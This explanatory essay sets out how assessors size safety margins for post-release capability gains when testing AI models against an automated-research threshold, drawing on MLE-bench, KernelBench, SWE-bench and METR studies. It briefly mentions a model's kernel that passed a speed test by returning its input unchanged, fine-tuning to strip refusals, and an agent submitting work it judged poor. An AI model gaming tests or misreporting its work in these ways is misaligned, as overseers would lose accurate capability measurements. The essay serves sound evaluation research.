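# Safety margins for capability gains made after release in assessments of automated AI research

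## What an assessment measures and why the score can rise later

Developers of large AI models test each new model for dangerous abilities before they release it or put it to wider use. One such ability is AI research, the work of the engineers and scientists who build these models. In Filan's interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, Barnes, co-founder of the AI evaluation organisation METR, said that once models can substantially speed up AI research, any other danger may follow very quickly, and that a thief who stole such a model could quickly reach those dangers too. The automated-research threshold is the level of AI research ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. Several companies have written one into their safety policies.

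The score that assessors compare with that threshold depends on the model and on the program, prompts and budget they gave it. With a better program, better prompts or a larger budget, the same model often scores higher a few months later. Assessors therefore leave a safety margin (or buffer), an amount they add to the measured capability or subtract from the threshold to allow for error and later gains.

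### How a test runs

A language model on its own only produces text. To get research work out of it, an assessor puts it in a scaffold, or harness, which is a program that turns the model into an agent by giving it tools and managing its context (the text it can see at any moment). Scaffolds vary a lot. To study what later improvements add to a model, METR (2024) built a basic scaffold that could only run Bash commands and Python code. In METR's most elaborate version, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a copy of the model trained on 8,947 human ratings picked the best. This kind of work is called elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do through prompting, tools, scaffolding or fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples).

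METR also published an example protocol for the whole assessment. The assessor first improves the agent on a set of practice tasks, then runs it on separate test tasks. The two sets are separate because the score from a prompt tuned to the test tasks would be a poor guide to how the model does on anything else. Each test task has a budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and METR recommends a budget worth at least twice what the human labour would cost. The assessor scores the runs, combines the scores into one number, and adjusts that number for what later work on the model might add before comparing it with the threshold.

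An agent can also succeed on one run and fail on the next by luck, so the protocol requires a confidence interval. If the case for safety depends on being 95% sure that the model is below the threshold, and the interval still includes the threshold, the assessor must either run the tasks again or treat the model as above it. The aim is an upper bound, a level that the assessor can confidently say the model's capability does not exceed. More runs alone can't establish one, because they only reduce the uncertainty about this agent in this scaffold and don't show how the model would perform in a better scaffold. Barnes told Filan that good evidence for upper bounds did not exist. She would have found it more reassuring if a model failed to learn a skill that the dangerous task clearly needs, even after fine-tuning, but models mostly do learn when given enough examples.

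Under METR's elicitation guidelines, the assessor reads the failed runs to better estimate what the model could do. METR (2024) calls some failures spurious, such as when a bug cuts off the task instructions or when the model refuses on ethical grounds, which a little fine-tuning would remove. The assessor either fixes the problem and reruns the task or counts the run as a success. A run still counts as a failure if the model reasoned wrongly about a difficult technical concept and nobody managed to correct this on the practice tasks. METR described the scheme as informed guesswork and had not yet carried out a full evaluation with it.

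### The tests that recur

RE-Bench comes closest to what assessors worry about. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes it as seven open-ended problems in machine learning research engineering, each meant to take a human expert about eight hours. The results of human machine learning engineers serve as the baseline.

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best predictive model for a dataset. In the standard set-up, an agent has 24 hours and one graphics processor (GPU) for each competition. The headline score is the share of attempts that would have earned at least a bronze medal against the human leaderboard.

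SWE-bench Verified tests ordinary programming. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents 500 real problem reports from open-source Python projects; the agent must change the code so that it passes tests the agent can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the company dropped the benchmark because at least 59.4% of the 138 hard problems in an audit had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions, and because every leading model that OpenAI probed could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts from memory. A later rise in scores on this benchmark may therefore come partly from recall.

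*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models write kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on a GPU. In each of its 250 tasks, a model receives working code for PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, and must write a faster equivalent. The score, fast_p, is the share of tasks on which the new code is correct and more than *p* times as fast as the old, so fast_1 counts every correct speed-up. These scores can be too high. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a faster baseline and stricter tests, and the average speed-up of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 1.43 times to 0.88 times, which is slower than PyTorch. One of the model's kernels had registered a 374-fold speed-up by returning its input unchanged, which was the right answer only because the test data contained no negative numbers.

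METR's time horizon puts models on a scale of human working time. It is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, including all of RE-Bench, that range from a second's work to around 30 hours, and timed people on most of them. They then fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures. If a task takes a human time *t*, the model's chance of success is

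p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks an 80% horizon too, which came out roughly five times shorter in the 2025 data. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, each model made about eight runs per task, most of the models in the same METR scaffold, so a time horizon also describes a model plus a scaffold.

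### Why a later score can be higher

The assessor may not have drawn out all of the model's ability. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score an assessor measured and the best score reachable with techniques known at that time. Chan and colleagues ran one model, GPT-4o, in three scaffolds that anyone could download. The model won medals in 0.8% of attempts with MLAB, 4.4% with OpenHands and 8.7% with AIDE. Part of the reason is that agents in MLAB and OpenHands tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes, while AIDE kept prompting the model to improve its answer until the 24 hours were up. An assessor who chose MLAB would have recorded less than a tenth of the medal rate the model could already reach with AIDE.

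The score can also rise because somebody invents a new method. The post-release gain is the rise in the best score reached with the same underlying model after its release, without a new pretraining run (the long and costly first stage of training). On SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of the original SWE-bench (OpenAI drew SWE-bench Verified from the same set), GPT-4 scored 2.7% in an early scaffold and 28.3% in a later one called CodeR. OpenAI concluded that risk assessments must consider what outsiders will add to a model. We can't tell from these two scores how much of the gain a careful assessor could have achieved on release day. A new leaderboard record counts as a post-release gain only if the underlying model has stayed the same. *The FM Agent* (2025), for instance, reports a system that beats all its baselines on MLE-bench, but measuring the scaffold's contribution requires running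 the same model in an older scaffold.

The remaining way to raise the best score after release is to use more compute on each task. This requires no discovery, so it is worth counting separately. Chan and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1-preview won medals in 16.9% of MLE-bench competitions with one attempt at each and in 34.1% with eight. On KernelBench's middle level, where several operations run in sequence, Ouyang and colleagues raised DeepSeek-V3's fast_1 score from 4% to 37% by drawing 100 samples per task instead of one.

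Spending more doesn't always help. DeepSeek-V3 never produced a correct kernel for one group of 34 tasks, even with 100 samples, and a second GPU made little difference to GPT-4o on MLE-bench because the agent apparently never tried to use it. The figures for repeated attempts also count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, but whoever spends the money still has to pick out the good attempt. That is easy for a kernel, which a computer can check and time, and harder for a Kaggle entry whose final score stays hidden.

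These changes tend to happen together. In February 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that runs SWE-bench Verified on many models, upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits at once. Scores improved significantly, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, but the total scores alone don't show how much each change contributed.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the threshold is a medal rate of 40% on a test like MLE-bench, and an assessor measures a new model at 20%.

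| Situation | Medal rate | Rise | Source of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor's own scaffold, one attempt | 20% | | |
| Best scaffold available at release, one attempt | 26% | 6 points | Elicitation gap |
| New scaffold a year later, one attempt | 34% | 8 points | Post-release gain |
| The same new scaffold, eight attempts | 44% | 10 points | More spent per task |

The model initially scored 20 points below the 40% threshold and later gained 24 points. It would have had to start below 16% to stay under the threshold with that gain. The table's split of the gain between rows depends on the order of the changes, although only the total matters for the threshold. If the extra attempts had come first, they might have been credited with some of the medals that the table credits to the new scaffold.

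Point gains on different benchmarks can't be compared directly, so researchers sometimes convert a gain into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to raise the score by the same amount. If a new scaffold raises a score as much as five times the training compute would, its compute-equivalent gain is 5.

### What the margin has to cover

Barnes distinguished two buffers in her conversation with Filan. One allows for scaling to the larger model that a developer is about to train. The other allows for further work on an existing model, which includes closing elicitation gaps and making post-release gains.

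The size of the gain after release depends on who is working with the model. The developer's own staff can fine-tune it, rebuild its scaffold and give it very large budgets. They are also the people best placed to use it for AI research, so restricting public access does not limit the gains they can make. Outside users usually have less access, but there are many of them and they try many things. METR warns that it is hard to put an upper bound on what clever prompting and tooling might achieve. Anyone who holds the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can fine-tune the model as they please, including to remove its refusals. They may have the weights because the developer published them or because someone stole them. METR mentions malicious or reckless outsiders of this kind alongside the developer.

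The reassessment interval is the time, or the growth in compute, that a developer allows before testing a model again. Developers often state it in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a new method needs half the compute for the same result, the compute in a run that uses it counts double. A safety margin for a model under the developer's control has to last only until the next test, provided the developer can still restrict the model if the result is bad. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall them, so the margin has to cover whatever anyone does with them afterwards.

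The assessor may call the model below the threshold only if *S* + *M* < *T*, where *S* is the top of the confidence interval around the measured score, *M* is the safety margin and *T* is the automated-research threshold, all on the same scale. METR proposes that evaluators state that they believe their margin is sufficient, and that someone check this later, either by asking another team to beat the score or by comparing the projection with what the model's agents eventually achieve.

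*M* is how far below the threshold a measured score must lie before an assessor may call the model below it. Later sections calculate its size from measured gains, but the evidence is limited. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, lists the effect of post-training enhancements among the open questions in the science of evaluation. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question".

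The argument for a large margin is that scaffolds and extra spending have multiplied the scores of unchanged models before and could do so again. The argument for a small margin is that a developer who has trained and tested a model competently has already made most of the easy gains. A third option is to set no fixed margin and rely on forecasts and repeated tests, on the ground that the gain varies too much with the model, the task and the people working on it for any single number to fit every case.

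## The case for a large margin

The case for a large margin rests on past gains, and the strength of that evidence depends on what else changed between the low score and the high one. A doubled score is weaker evidence if the second team spent thirty times as much on each task or wrote its scaffold with the benchmark in mind.

### Gains measured in training compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to estimate the size of these gains. It surveyed techniques that improve a model after its initial training and sorted them into five kinds: teaching the model to use tools such as a calculator or a web browser, changing the prompt, putting the model in a scaffold, picking the best of many candidate answers, and producing better data for fine-tuning. The models it covered, such as GPT-3 and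 PaLM, are long out of date, so its numbers are now of historical interest.

The gains came from benchmarks with different units, so Davidson and colleagues converted them all into compute-equivalent gains. If *C* is the compute that went into training a model, and *C′* is the compute a developer would need to match the enhanced model's score by training alone, then

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

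A gain of 5, the figure in the worked example, means that a developer who trained a model with 10²⁴ arithmetic operations would need 5 × 10²⁴ to get the same score without the enhancement.

Davidson and colleagues worked only from published results, which rarely allow the exact ratio to be calculated. They mostly looked for a small model that, with the enhancement, beat a larger one without it. In one case, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion weights wrote 100 solutions to each maths word problem, and a fine-tuned copy of the model chose which to submit. With this method, the smaller model beat the version with 175 billion weights, which had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 26-fold.

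Most of the enhancements improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. The fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Some enhancements added nothing to the cost of each answer, while the maths system made each answer about 200 times as expensive.

The coding results also depended on using more compute to run the models. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, GPT-3.5 in a tree-search scaffold called LATS did better than GPT-4 with a basic prompt. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 had taken ten times as much compute to train as GPT-3.5, but LATS used about 80 times as much compute per problem as a single direct answer. In AlphaCode, a family of code-writing models, a version with 300 million weights that generated a million samples per problem beat one with 9 billion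 weights that generated a thousand. The larger model had taken about 100 times as much compute to train.

Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate in their survey. Researchers tend to report the benchmarks that make their method look good. Some developers had also trained their largest models inefficiently, which makes a small enhanced model look better by comparison. When Davidson and colleagues looked at a different set of models, they found a much smaller gain from step-by-step prompting. They gave no figure for many scaffolds, because a bare model can't run code or browse the web, and so can't do the task however much compute goes into training it.

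Davidson and colleagues still thought that the estimates were informative in aggregate, and that cheap enhancements could improve a model as much as ten to a hundred times more pretraining. They advised developers to treat a measured capability as a lower bound and to apply safeguards before a model reaches the level that worries them. If a developer retests its models after every fourfold growth in compute, an enhancement equivalent to a fivefold growth would exceed the whole interval between two tests, at least on the tasks it helps with. Several enhancements together could do more, although Davidson and colleagues suspected that the gains don't simply multiply.

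### Four weeks of work on GPU kernels

More recent evidence comes from work that AI developers do themselves. In February 2025, METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* introduced KernelAgent, a scaffold for writing GPU kernels. It makes eight attempts at a problem in parallel. Each time one finishes, it starts another from the original code or a finished attempt, taking their speed into account when choosing. METR allowed 300 attempts per problem, or 40 for OpenAI's o1, which cost eight times as much to run. The agent could test its kernels and had documentation for two GPU programming languages.

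For each problem, METR took the fastest kernel that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1 had written. On average, these kernels ran 1.81 times as fast as the original code. The equivalent figure from the original KernelBench results was 1.05, so the speed-up had risen from 5% to 81%. The project took METR about four engineer-weeks.

This comparison uses the same models, but METR spent up to $35 per agent, against about $1 in the original work. METR also wrote KernelAgent specifically for KernelBench and tuned the prompts. It removed 45 faulty tasks and changed how the benchmark measured time, which may also have affected the comparison. The starting point was low partly because Ouyang and colleagues were mainly interested in whether the code was correct.

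Tree search and repeated sampling were already familiar techniques by then, so most of the rise from 1.05 to 1.81 looks like an elicitation gap plus extra spending. A careful assessor could have found it earlier. The rise still supports a large margin for anyone who tests a model as cheaply as the original study did. METR's figure was not the maximum either, because the speed-ups were still growing at 200 to 300 attempts. METR said its results likely underestimated what the models could do.

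METR also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,200 of the best kernels and tested it on 14 tasks that were based on recent AI models and were not in the training set. This closed almost all of the gap between GPT-4o and the newer o3-mini. METR warned that the sample was small. The training examples also came from all of METR's agents, so GPT-4o was partly learning from the solutions of stronger models. On release day, the developer of the world's best model has no stronger model to copy from, though it can train the model on that model's own best attempts. A year later, better models will exist, and anyone able to fine-tune the old one can train it on their output.

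These results did not show that the models could replace kernel engineers, and METR did not claim they did. METR had no human results on the same tasks, and the code the agents had to speed up was simple PyTorch, which is much easier to improve than code that experts have already optimised. The agents failed when METR asked them to adapt FlashAttention 2, a well-known expert kernel, to new constraints. METR estimated that leading developers spend around five engineer-years on this sort of optimisation for each model architecture.

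### Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified

A wide gap also appeared in ordinary programming. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified in tests by Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), while the best public scaffold known to use the model scored 62.2%.

Pimpale and colleagues used a deliberately simple scaffold. It gave the model a Bash shell, a Python shell and a file editor, and stopped each run after 50 messages or 2 million tokens. They say the top scaffolds usually allow more compute and often build in knowledge of the benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified this can mean separate prompts for finding the bug, writing tests and trying again. These steps would help with many real bugs too, but a scaffold written around them would help less with a different kind of task, such as designing an experiment.

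The 29-point gap reflects both weak initial testing and later progress. Let *R* be the best score that anyone could have reached with the techniques known when the model came out. The elicitation gap is then *R* − 33, and the post-release gain is 62.2 − *R*. The developer's own score at release is the natural estimate of *R*, if it is for the same version of the model. Developers release several versions under one name, which is why Chan and colleagues gave the date of the Claude 3.5 Sonnet they tested. If *R* were 50, 17 points would be due to the simple scaffold and 12 to later work. An assessor who used the simple scaffold would need a margin of 29 points, while one who had matched the developer's score would need only 12.

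Pimpale and colleagues also forecast scores for January 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, they forecast 54% with simple scaffolds and 87% with the best ones. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, they forecast 55% and 66%, and they thought the gap was smaller because people had put far less effort into Cybench scaffolds. If they are right, a small gap on a benchmark may only mean that few people have tried to build better scaffolds for it. RE-Bench, the closest of these tests to AI research, had no public results from heavily optimised scaffolds, so assessors know least about possible gains on the tasks most relevant to the threshold.

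### Better scaffolds on MLE-bench

MLE-bench has the best record of how much new scaffolds add to the same model. Most comparisons start with AIDE, a scaffold in which the model drafts several solutions, then repeatedly debugs or improves them in a branching search. *AIDE* (2025) reports that, on the 22 easiest competitions, o1-preview made valid submissions in 63.6% of attempts without the scaffold and 92.4% with it.

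The paper also describes o1-preview's medal rate in AIDE, 16.9%, as nearly four times that of OpenHands. This overstates the scaffold's effect, because Chan and colleagues ran OpenHands with GPT-4o, a weaker model. With GPT-4o in both scaffolds and 24 hours for each competition, AIDE won about twice as many medals as OpenHands. AIDE's makers built it for Kaggle competitions, while OpenHands is a general-purpose scaffold. More time made less difference, raising GPT-4o's medal rate in AIDE from 8.7% with 24 hours to 11.8% with 100.

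AIDE has the lowest score in newer comparisons. In *MARS*, Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested it against two other scaffolds, AIRA-dojo and their own, also called MARS. With the MARS scaffold, the model splits its program into modules that it can test separately and records lessons from comparing each solution with the best one so far. The search favours solutions that run quickly. Every run had 24 hours and one A100 GPU per competition, except those of MARS+, a larger version of MARS.

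| Scaffold | Gemini 2.5 Pro, medal rate | Gemini 3 Pro Preview, medal rate |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 23.1% | 32.4% |
| AIRA-dojo | 24.4% | 37.8% |
| MARS | 43.1% | 56.0% |
| MARS+ (two searches at once, two H100 GPUs) | not tested | 62.7% |

Moving from AIDE to MARS on the same hardware raised Gemini 3 Pro Preview's medal rate by about 24 points. The scaffold mattered more than the model, since the older Gemini in MARS beat the newer one in AIDE by more than ten points. On the 15 hardest competitions, the newer model's medal rate rose from 17.8% to 37.8%, although these rates represent only about 8 and 17 medals in 45 attempts each.

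On equal hardware, a 24-hour run of MARS cost $60.5, against $39.0 for AIRA-dojo, because MARS keeps more material in the model's context. But Chen and colleagues tried a four-hour version that cost $9.6, and it won medals in 28.4% of attempts, more than either older scaffold did with Gemini 2.5 Pro in 24 hours. Extra spending therefore can't explain the whole gain.

Knowledge of the benchmark may explain a little of the gain. Chen and colleagues gave MARS steps specific to machine learning competitions, such as analysing the dataset first and trying simple ideas before complex ones. They also compared variants of its search and memory on 22 of the 75 test competitions. But their checks found no broken rules, and no medal-winning program was more than 60% similar to a leading public solution.

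Other teams have reached similar scores with the same model. *Pro² Agent* (2026) lists four published results for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, including both versions of MARS, and they range from 50.7% to 64.4%. Small differences between these results mean little because each team used its own set-up. *Praxist* (2026) declines to compare its own runs with the public leaderboard for that reason. Part of the general rise in scores also comes from heavier use of compute during the task, to which *AIRA_2* (2026) attributes the strong results of recent agents.

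The apparent size of a gain depends heavily on which older scaffold is used for comparison. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) presents a system called AiScientist that won medals in 81.82% of attempts at the 22 easiest competitions with each of two models, Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-5. AIDE, an older scaffold, won medals in 45.45% of attempts with Gemini 3 Flash and 34.85% with GLM-5. But AIDE was no longer the best alternative. The strongest alternative with Gemini 3 Flash was only 4.55 points behind AiScientist, which is one competition in 22, and the strongest with GLM-5 was 16.67 points behind.

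An assessor who had tested Gemini 3 Flash in AIDE would have needed a margin of 36 points to cover AiScientist's score, but only 5 points with the best rival scaffold. For GLM-5, the margins are 47 and 17 points. The case for a large margin is therefore much stronger when assessors rely on an old public scaffold than when they keep up with newer ones, though 17 points is still a large gap.

People who hold the weights can also train the model further. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) trained a very small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, by trial and error to do machine learning engineering. The trained model beat GPT-4o on 9 of 12 tasks, even though GPT-4o had a choice of several scaffolds. On tasks where it lost to larger models, it did significantly better than the original Qwen model in the AIDE scaffold. Twelve tasks are too few to support a general figure,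 but an assessor who had only tried prompts and scaffolds on Qwen would have missed this gain.

### Scaffolds that improve themselves

Writing a better scaffold used to take people weeks or years. Models can now do much of this work. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system that keeps an archive of coding agents and has selected agents rewrite their own code to produce new ones. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a software problem.

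The cleanest test of such a loop on AI research tasks is *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from the company Weco AI. The test started with a pared-down version of AIDE running on Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model, proposed changes to the scaffold's code. The system tried each new version on a set of tasks in machine learning, algorithm design and scaffold design, and graded the solutions on data that the agent couldn't see. It kept a change only if the grade beat the best so far. The model inside the scaffold and the dollar budget for each task stayed fixed.

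In eight days the system tried 99 changes and kept seven, which raised the average grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, the result of two years of human work, scored 0.749 on the same tasks. So about three-fifths of the rise only brought the scaffold up to a level people had already reached, and the rest went beyond it. Picking the best of so many noisy grades also favours changes that scored well by luck. And one of the changes repaired a faulty scoring script, which may have raised the grade without making the agent better at research.

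Results on tasks outside the search are therefore more convincing. Srikanth and colleagues tried the final agent on four other benchmarks, including 22 MLE-bench competitions, and it matched or beat the human-built agent on all four. The gains were uneven, and a version from the middle of the run did better on MLE-bench than the final one. Two repeat runs of the search kept only two and four changes. They also tested whether an improved agent was better than the human-built one at improving scaffolds, but with three runs each the result was inconclusive. These results are some evidence for steady gains without human effort, but there is no evidence yet that the gains accelerate.

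Automatic search can also improve scaffolds that people have already worked on for a long time. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent the code, scores and full records of every earlier scaffold and asked it to write better ones. They tested the new scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 long tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer.

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.6, tasks passed | Claude Haiku 4.5, tasks passed |
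|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic's own coding agent) | 58.0% | 27.5% |
| Terminus 2 | 62.9% | 28.3% |
| Terminus-KIRA | 74.7% | 33.7% |
| Meta-Harness | 76.4% | 37.6% |

An assessor who used Anthropic's own product would have scored Opus 4.6 more than 18 points lower than one who used Meta-Harness. But people had already achieved most of that gain. The Meta-Harness search started from Terminus 2 and Terminus-KIRA, and its result beat the better of them by only 1.7 points with Opus 4.6 and 3.9 points with Haiku 4.5. ForgeCode, a scaffold built by human engineers, scored even higher than Meta-Harness with Opus 4.6, at 81.8%, but Lee and colleagues could not reproduce that result from its public code.

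They also searched and scored on the same 89 tasks, so some of the gain may not carry over to other work. In their text classification experiments, with the model fixed, the new scaffold beat the best human-designed one by 7.7 points on fresh examples from the datasets used in the search, but by 2.9 points on nine datasets the search had never touched. Scaffolds can also carry over between models. One that the search developed for maths problems with a single small model raised the average score of five models by 4.7 points.

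Newer studies keep the test tasks out of the search. *HarnessFlow* (2026) compares scaffolds under the same model and the same limits per task, and allows the search only 15 candidates. *AutoSaddler* (2026) and *Mixture of Self-Improving Branches For Agent Harness Optimization* (2026) also choose scaffolds on one set of tasks and score them on another. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well different models improve scaffolds, found that leading models can raise an agent's score on hidden tests, but that the gains vary a lot from task to task. *CoTrace* (2026) also trains the model on records of the search, so that the scaffold and the weights improve in turn.

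A typical run of Lee and colleagues' search tried about 60 scaffolds and finished within a few hours. An assessor could run the same kind of search before release, and the measured score would then include any improvement it found. But the assessor can only run the search with models that exist at the time. Lee and colleagues think their method became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents improved, and in Weco's experiment a stronger model rewrote a weaker model's scaffold. If a model stays in use for a year, newer models will be able to write better scaffolds for it than any model could at its release. By then the newer models will often be the greater worry, but they will have had their own assessments, while the old model may still be running under safeguards that its developer chose based on its score at release.

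## The case for a small margin

Many of the largest gains so far started from a low base, such as a minimal test or a scaffold that let the model stop early. Later scaffolds have less to add when the developer has already trained the model to use tools, pursue a goal over many steps and check its own work, because that training teaches the model much of what a scaffold used to supply. If the assessor also tests such a model in a competent scaffold, a margin of a few points might be enough.

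### What METR added to GPT-4

In March 2024, METR published an experiment that measured, on the same scale, how much OpenAI's post-training (all the training a model gets after pretraining) had improved GPT-4 and how much METR could improve it afterwards. The models are now only of historical interest.

METR compared six agents. The weakest was the raw pretrained GPT-4 in METR's basic scaffold, with a short demonstration of how an agent behaves. The second used the same scaffold with OpenAI's first public version of the model, and the third used the June 2023 update. The other three kept the June model and changed only the scaffold. METR first switched to OpenAI's chat format, then added tools for browsing, editing files, viewing images and structured reasoning, and finally added the reward model that picks the best of eight proposed actions.

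Each agent tried 195 tasks from 12 families, with 500,000 tokens per task. METR intended that budget to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need, and success rates had levelled off by the time the agents reached it. The raw model succeeded on 5% of the tasks (±2 points), and the June version in the same scaffold succeeded on 30% (±6). OpenAI's post-training therefore added about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 did in METR's best scaffold. METR's own tools, prompts and reward model, which took about a year to develop, raised the rate to 38% (±6), but that rise was not statistically significant.

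METR took this as tentative evidence that it is hard to make an agent dramatically more capable once somebody has competently fine-tuned the model for agent work. But the same data are also consistent with a fairly large gain. If the two error ranges were independent, the gain would be 8 points, plus or minus about 8.5, so it could be anything from zero to about 16 points. The true range may be narrower, because the agents all did the same tasks. An assessor who needs an upper bound still has to plan for the top of the range, even though the gain was not statistically significant.

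The tasks also had little to do with AI research. Question answering and reasoning carried 61% of the weight, and coding and computer work carried 36%. A single machine learning task, fine-tuning an image model to recognise types of food, carried about 1%.

METR gave reasons why its estimates might be too high. It chose tasks whose difficulty would separate these particular agents, and it kept some task families only if an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo had solved at least one task in them. It also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, which makes OpenAI's post-training look more valuable than it was.

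Other problems may have made the estimates too low. OpenAI had probably optimised the model more for everyday tasks than for dangerous ones, so there may be more easy gains left on dangerous tasks. METR could only fine-tune through OpenAI's public service, without access to the weights. It also hadn't tried some obvious techniques, such as fine-tuning the model on human demonstrations of good actions.

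Two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model, so good post-training doesn't make up for an assessor's poor choice of scaffold. METR's KernelAgent later got much better results from models that had already been post-trained, though it used a bigger budget and a scaffold written for the benchmark.

### Coding products against simple scaffolds

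AI companies have since put a great deal of work into their coding products, which might therefore outperform any scaffold an assessor writes. In February 2026, METR checked whether Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would give longer time horizons than its usual scaffolds.

Those scaffolds are ReAct and Triframe. In ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. In Triframe, before each action, one call to the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out the highest-rated one. Codex is a simple loop like ReAct, with a better tool for editing files. Claude Code is also a loop, but it can start extra copies of the model to search code or plan. Both products give the model much more elaborate instructions, and each company tuned its product for its own models.

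METR compared the scaffolds with a bootstrap, a method for estimating how much a result depends on which tasks happened to be in the test. A computer draws at random from the real results, allowing repeats, until it has a set of the same size. It then calculates each scaffold's time horizon, records which is longer, and repeats the process many times. If one scaffold were clearly better, it would have the longer time horizon in nearly every sample.

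With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in about half of the samples (50.7%). With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Triframe usually came out ahead, but not often enough for the difference to be statistically significant.

METR then checked whether the token budget had limited the products' performance. Opus 4.5 got 8 million tokens per task and GPT-5 got 16 million, whichever scaffold they ran in. Claude Code's results had not clearly levelled off by the end of its budget, so METR ran it again with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

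The test had other limitations. METR's adapted versions of the two products were still rough, and METR thought that small changes, such as telling the agents not to give up early, might help moderately. It also used the ordinary GPT-5 rather than OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex, which might work much better in Codex. METR doubted that GPT-5-Codex would more than double the time horizon, but a margin that missed a doubling would still miss a large gain.

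The percentages also show how often one scaffold won, but not by how much. Modest differences are hard to measure at the top of METR's scale. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the results depend more on choices in the analysis as models come close to solving the whole test. Correcting one modelling mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

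METR also had an advantage because it compared each product with the scaffold that seemed to suit the model. In preliminary runs, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe. An assessor with only one scaffold might have underestimated one of the models.

Some users of these products find the result hard to believe. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the change in what AI could do for software engineers between April and December 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex, not from better models, and criticises METR for not testing them. In a reply on the forum LessWrong, a METR researcher said that METR had tested both, as well as other scaffolds from the literature. Earlier informal tests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had found no major improvement either.

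Both sides could be right, because people mostly use these products interactively and check the work, while METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to respond. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once identified its solution as poor at the last step of its plan, but submitted it anyway. A product can make an engineer much faster without letting the model do longer tasks unaided. If the concern is full automation, the unaided tasks matter most for the automated-research threshold, but a threshold based on how much AI speeds up human researchers would also need to count the interactive gains.

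### Minimal scaffolds on other tests

Other teams have compared elaborate scaffolds with mini-SWE-agent, which is about 100 lines of Python and gives the model only a command line. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports that with Opus 4.5, mini-SWE-agent scored 76.8% on SWE-bench Verified and the far more elaborate OpenHands scored 77.6%. With the much older GPT-4o, published scores ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold. The survey also found that developers' own reported scores for Claude and Gemini models were 2 to 4 points higher than the best open-source results, and attributed the gap to prompts, answer selection and extra compute. That gap is a rough estimate of what an assessor with a good public scaffold would miss on this benchmark.

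*Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a plateau in the gains from scaffolding. A command line, a file editor and a few notes about the project raise an agent's success rate steeply, but further work on the scaffold mostly makes the agent safer and more convenient. The paper offers this as an intuition, not a measured curve.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models on a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, after repairing or removing faulty tasks. Each model ran in mini-SWE-agent and two richer scaffolds, Pi and OpenCode. The gap between a model's scores in its best and worst scaffolds was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. Across all runs, the choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in success, the choice of model 2.7% and the task 32%.

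These small gaps are partly a ceiling effect. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, so no scaffold could have added more than about 5 points. Inkling had more room to improve. On the 51 hardest tasks, it solved 21 in Pi and 32 in OpenCode, a difference of more than 20 points. An assessor who looked only at the strongest models' averages would have missed this difference.

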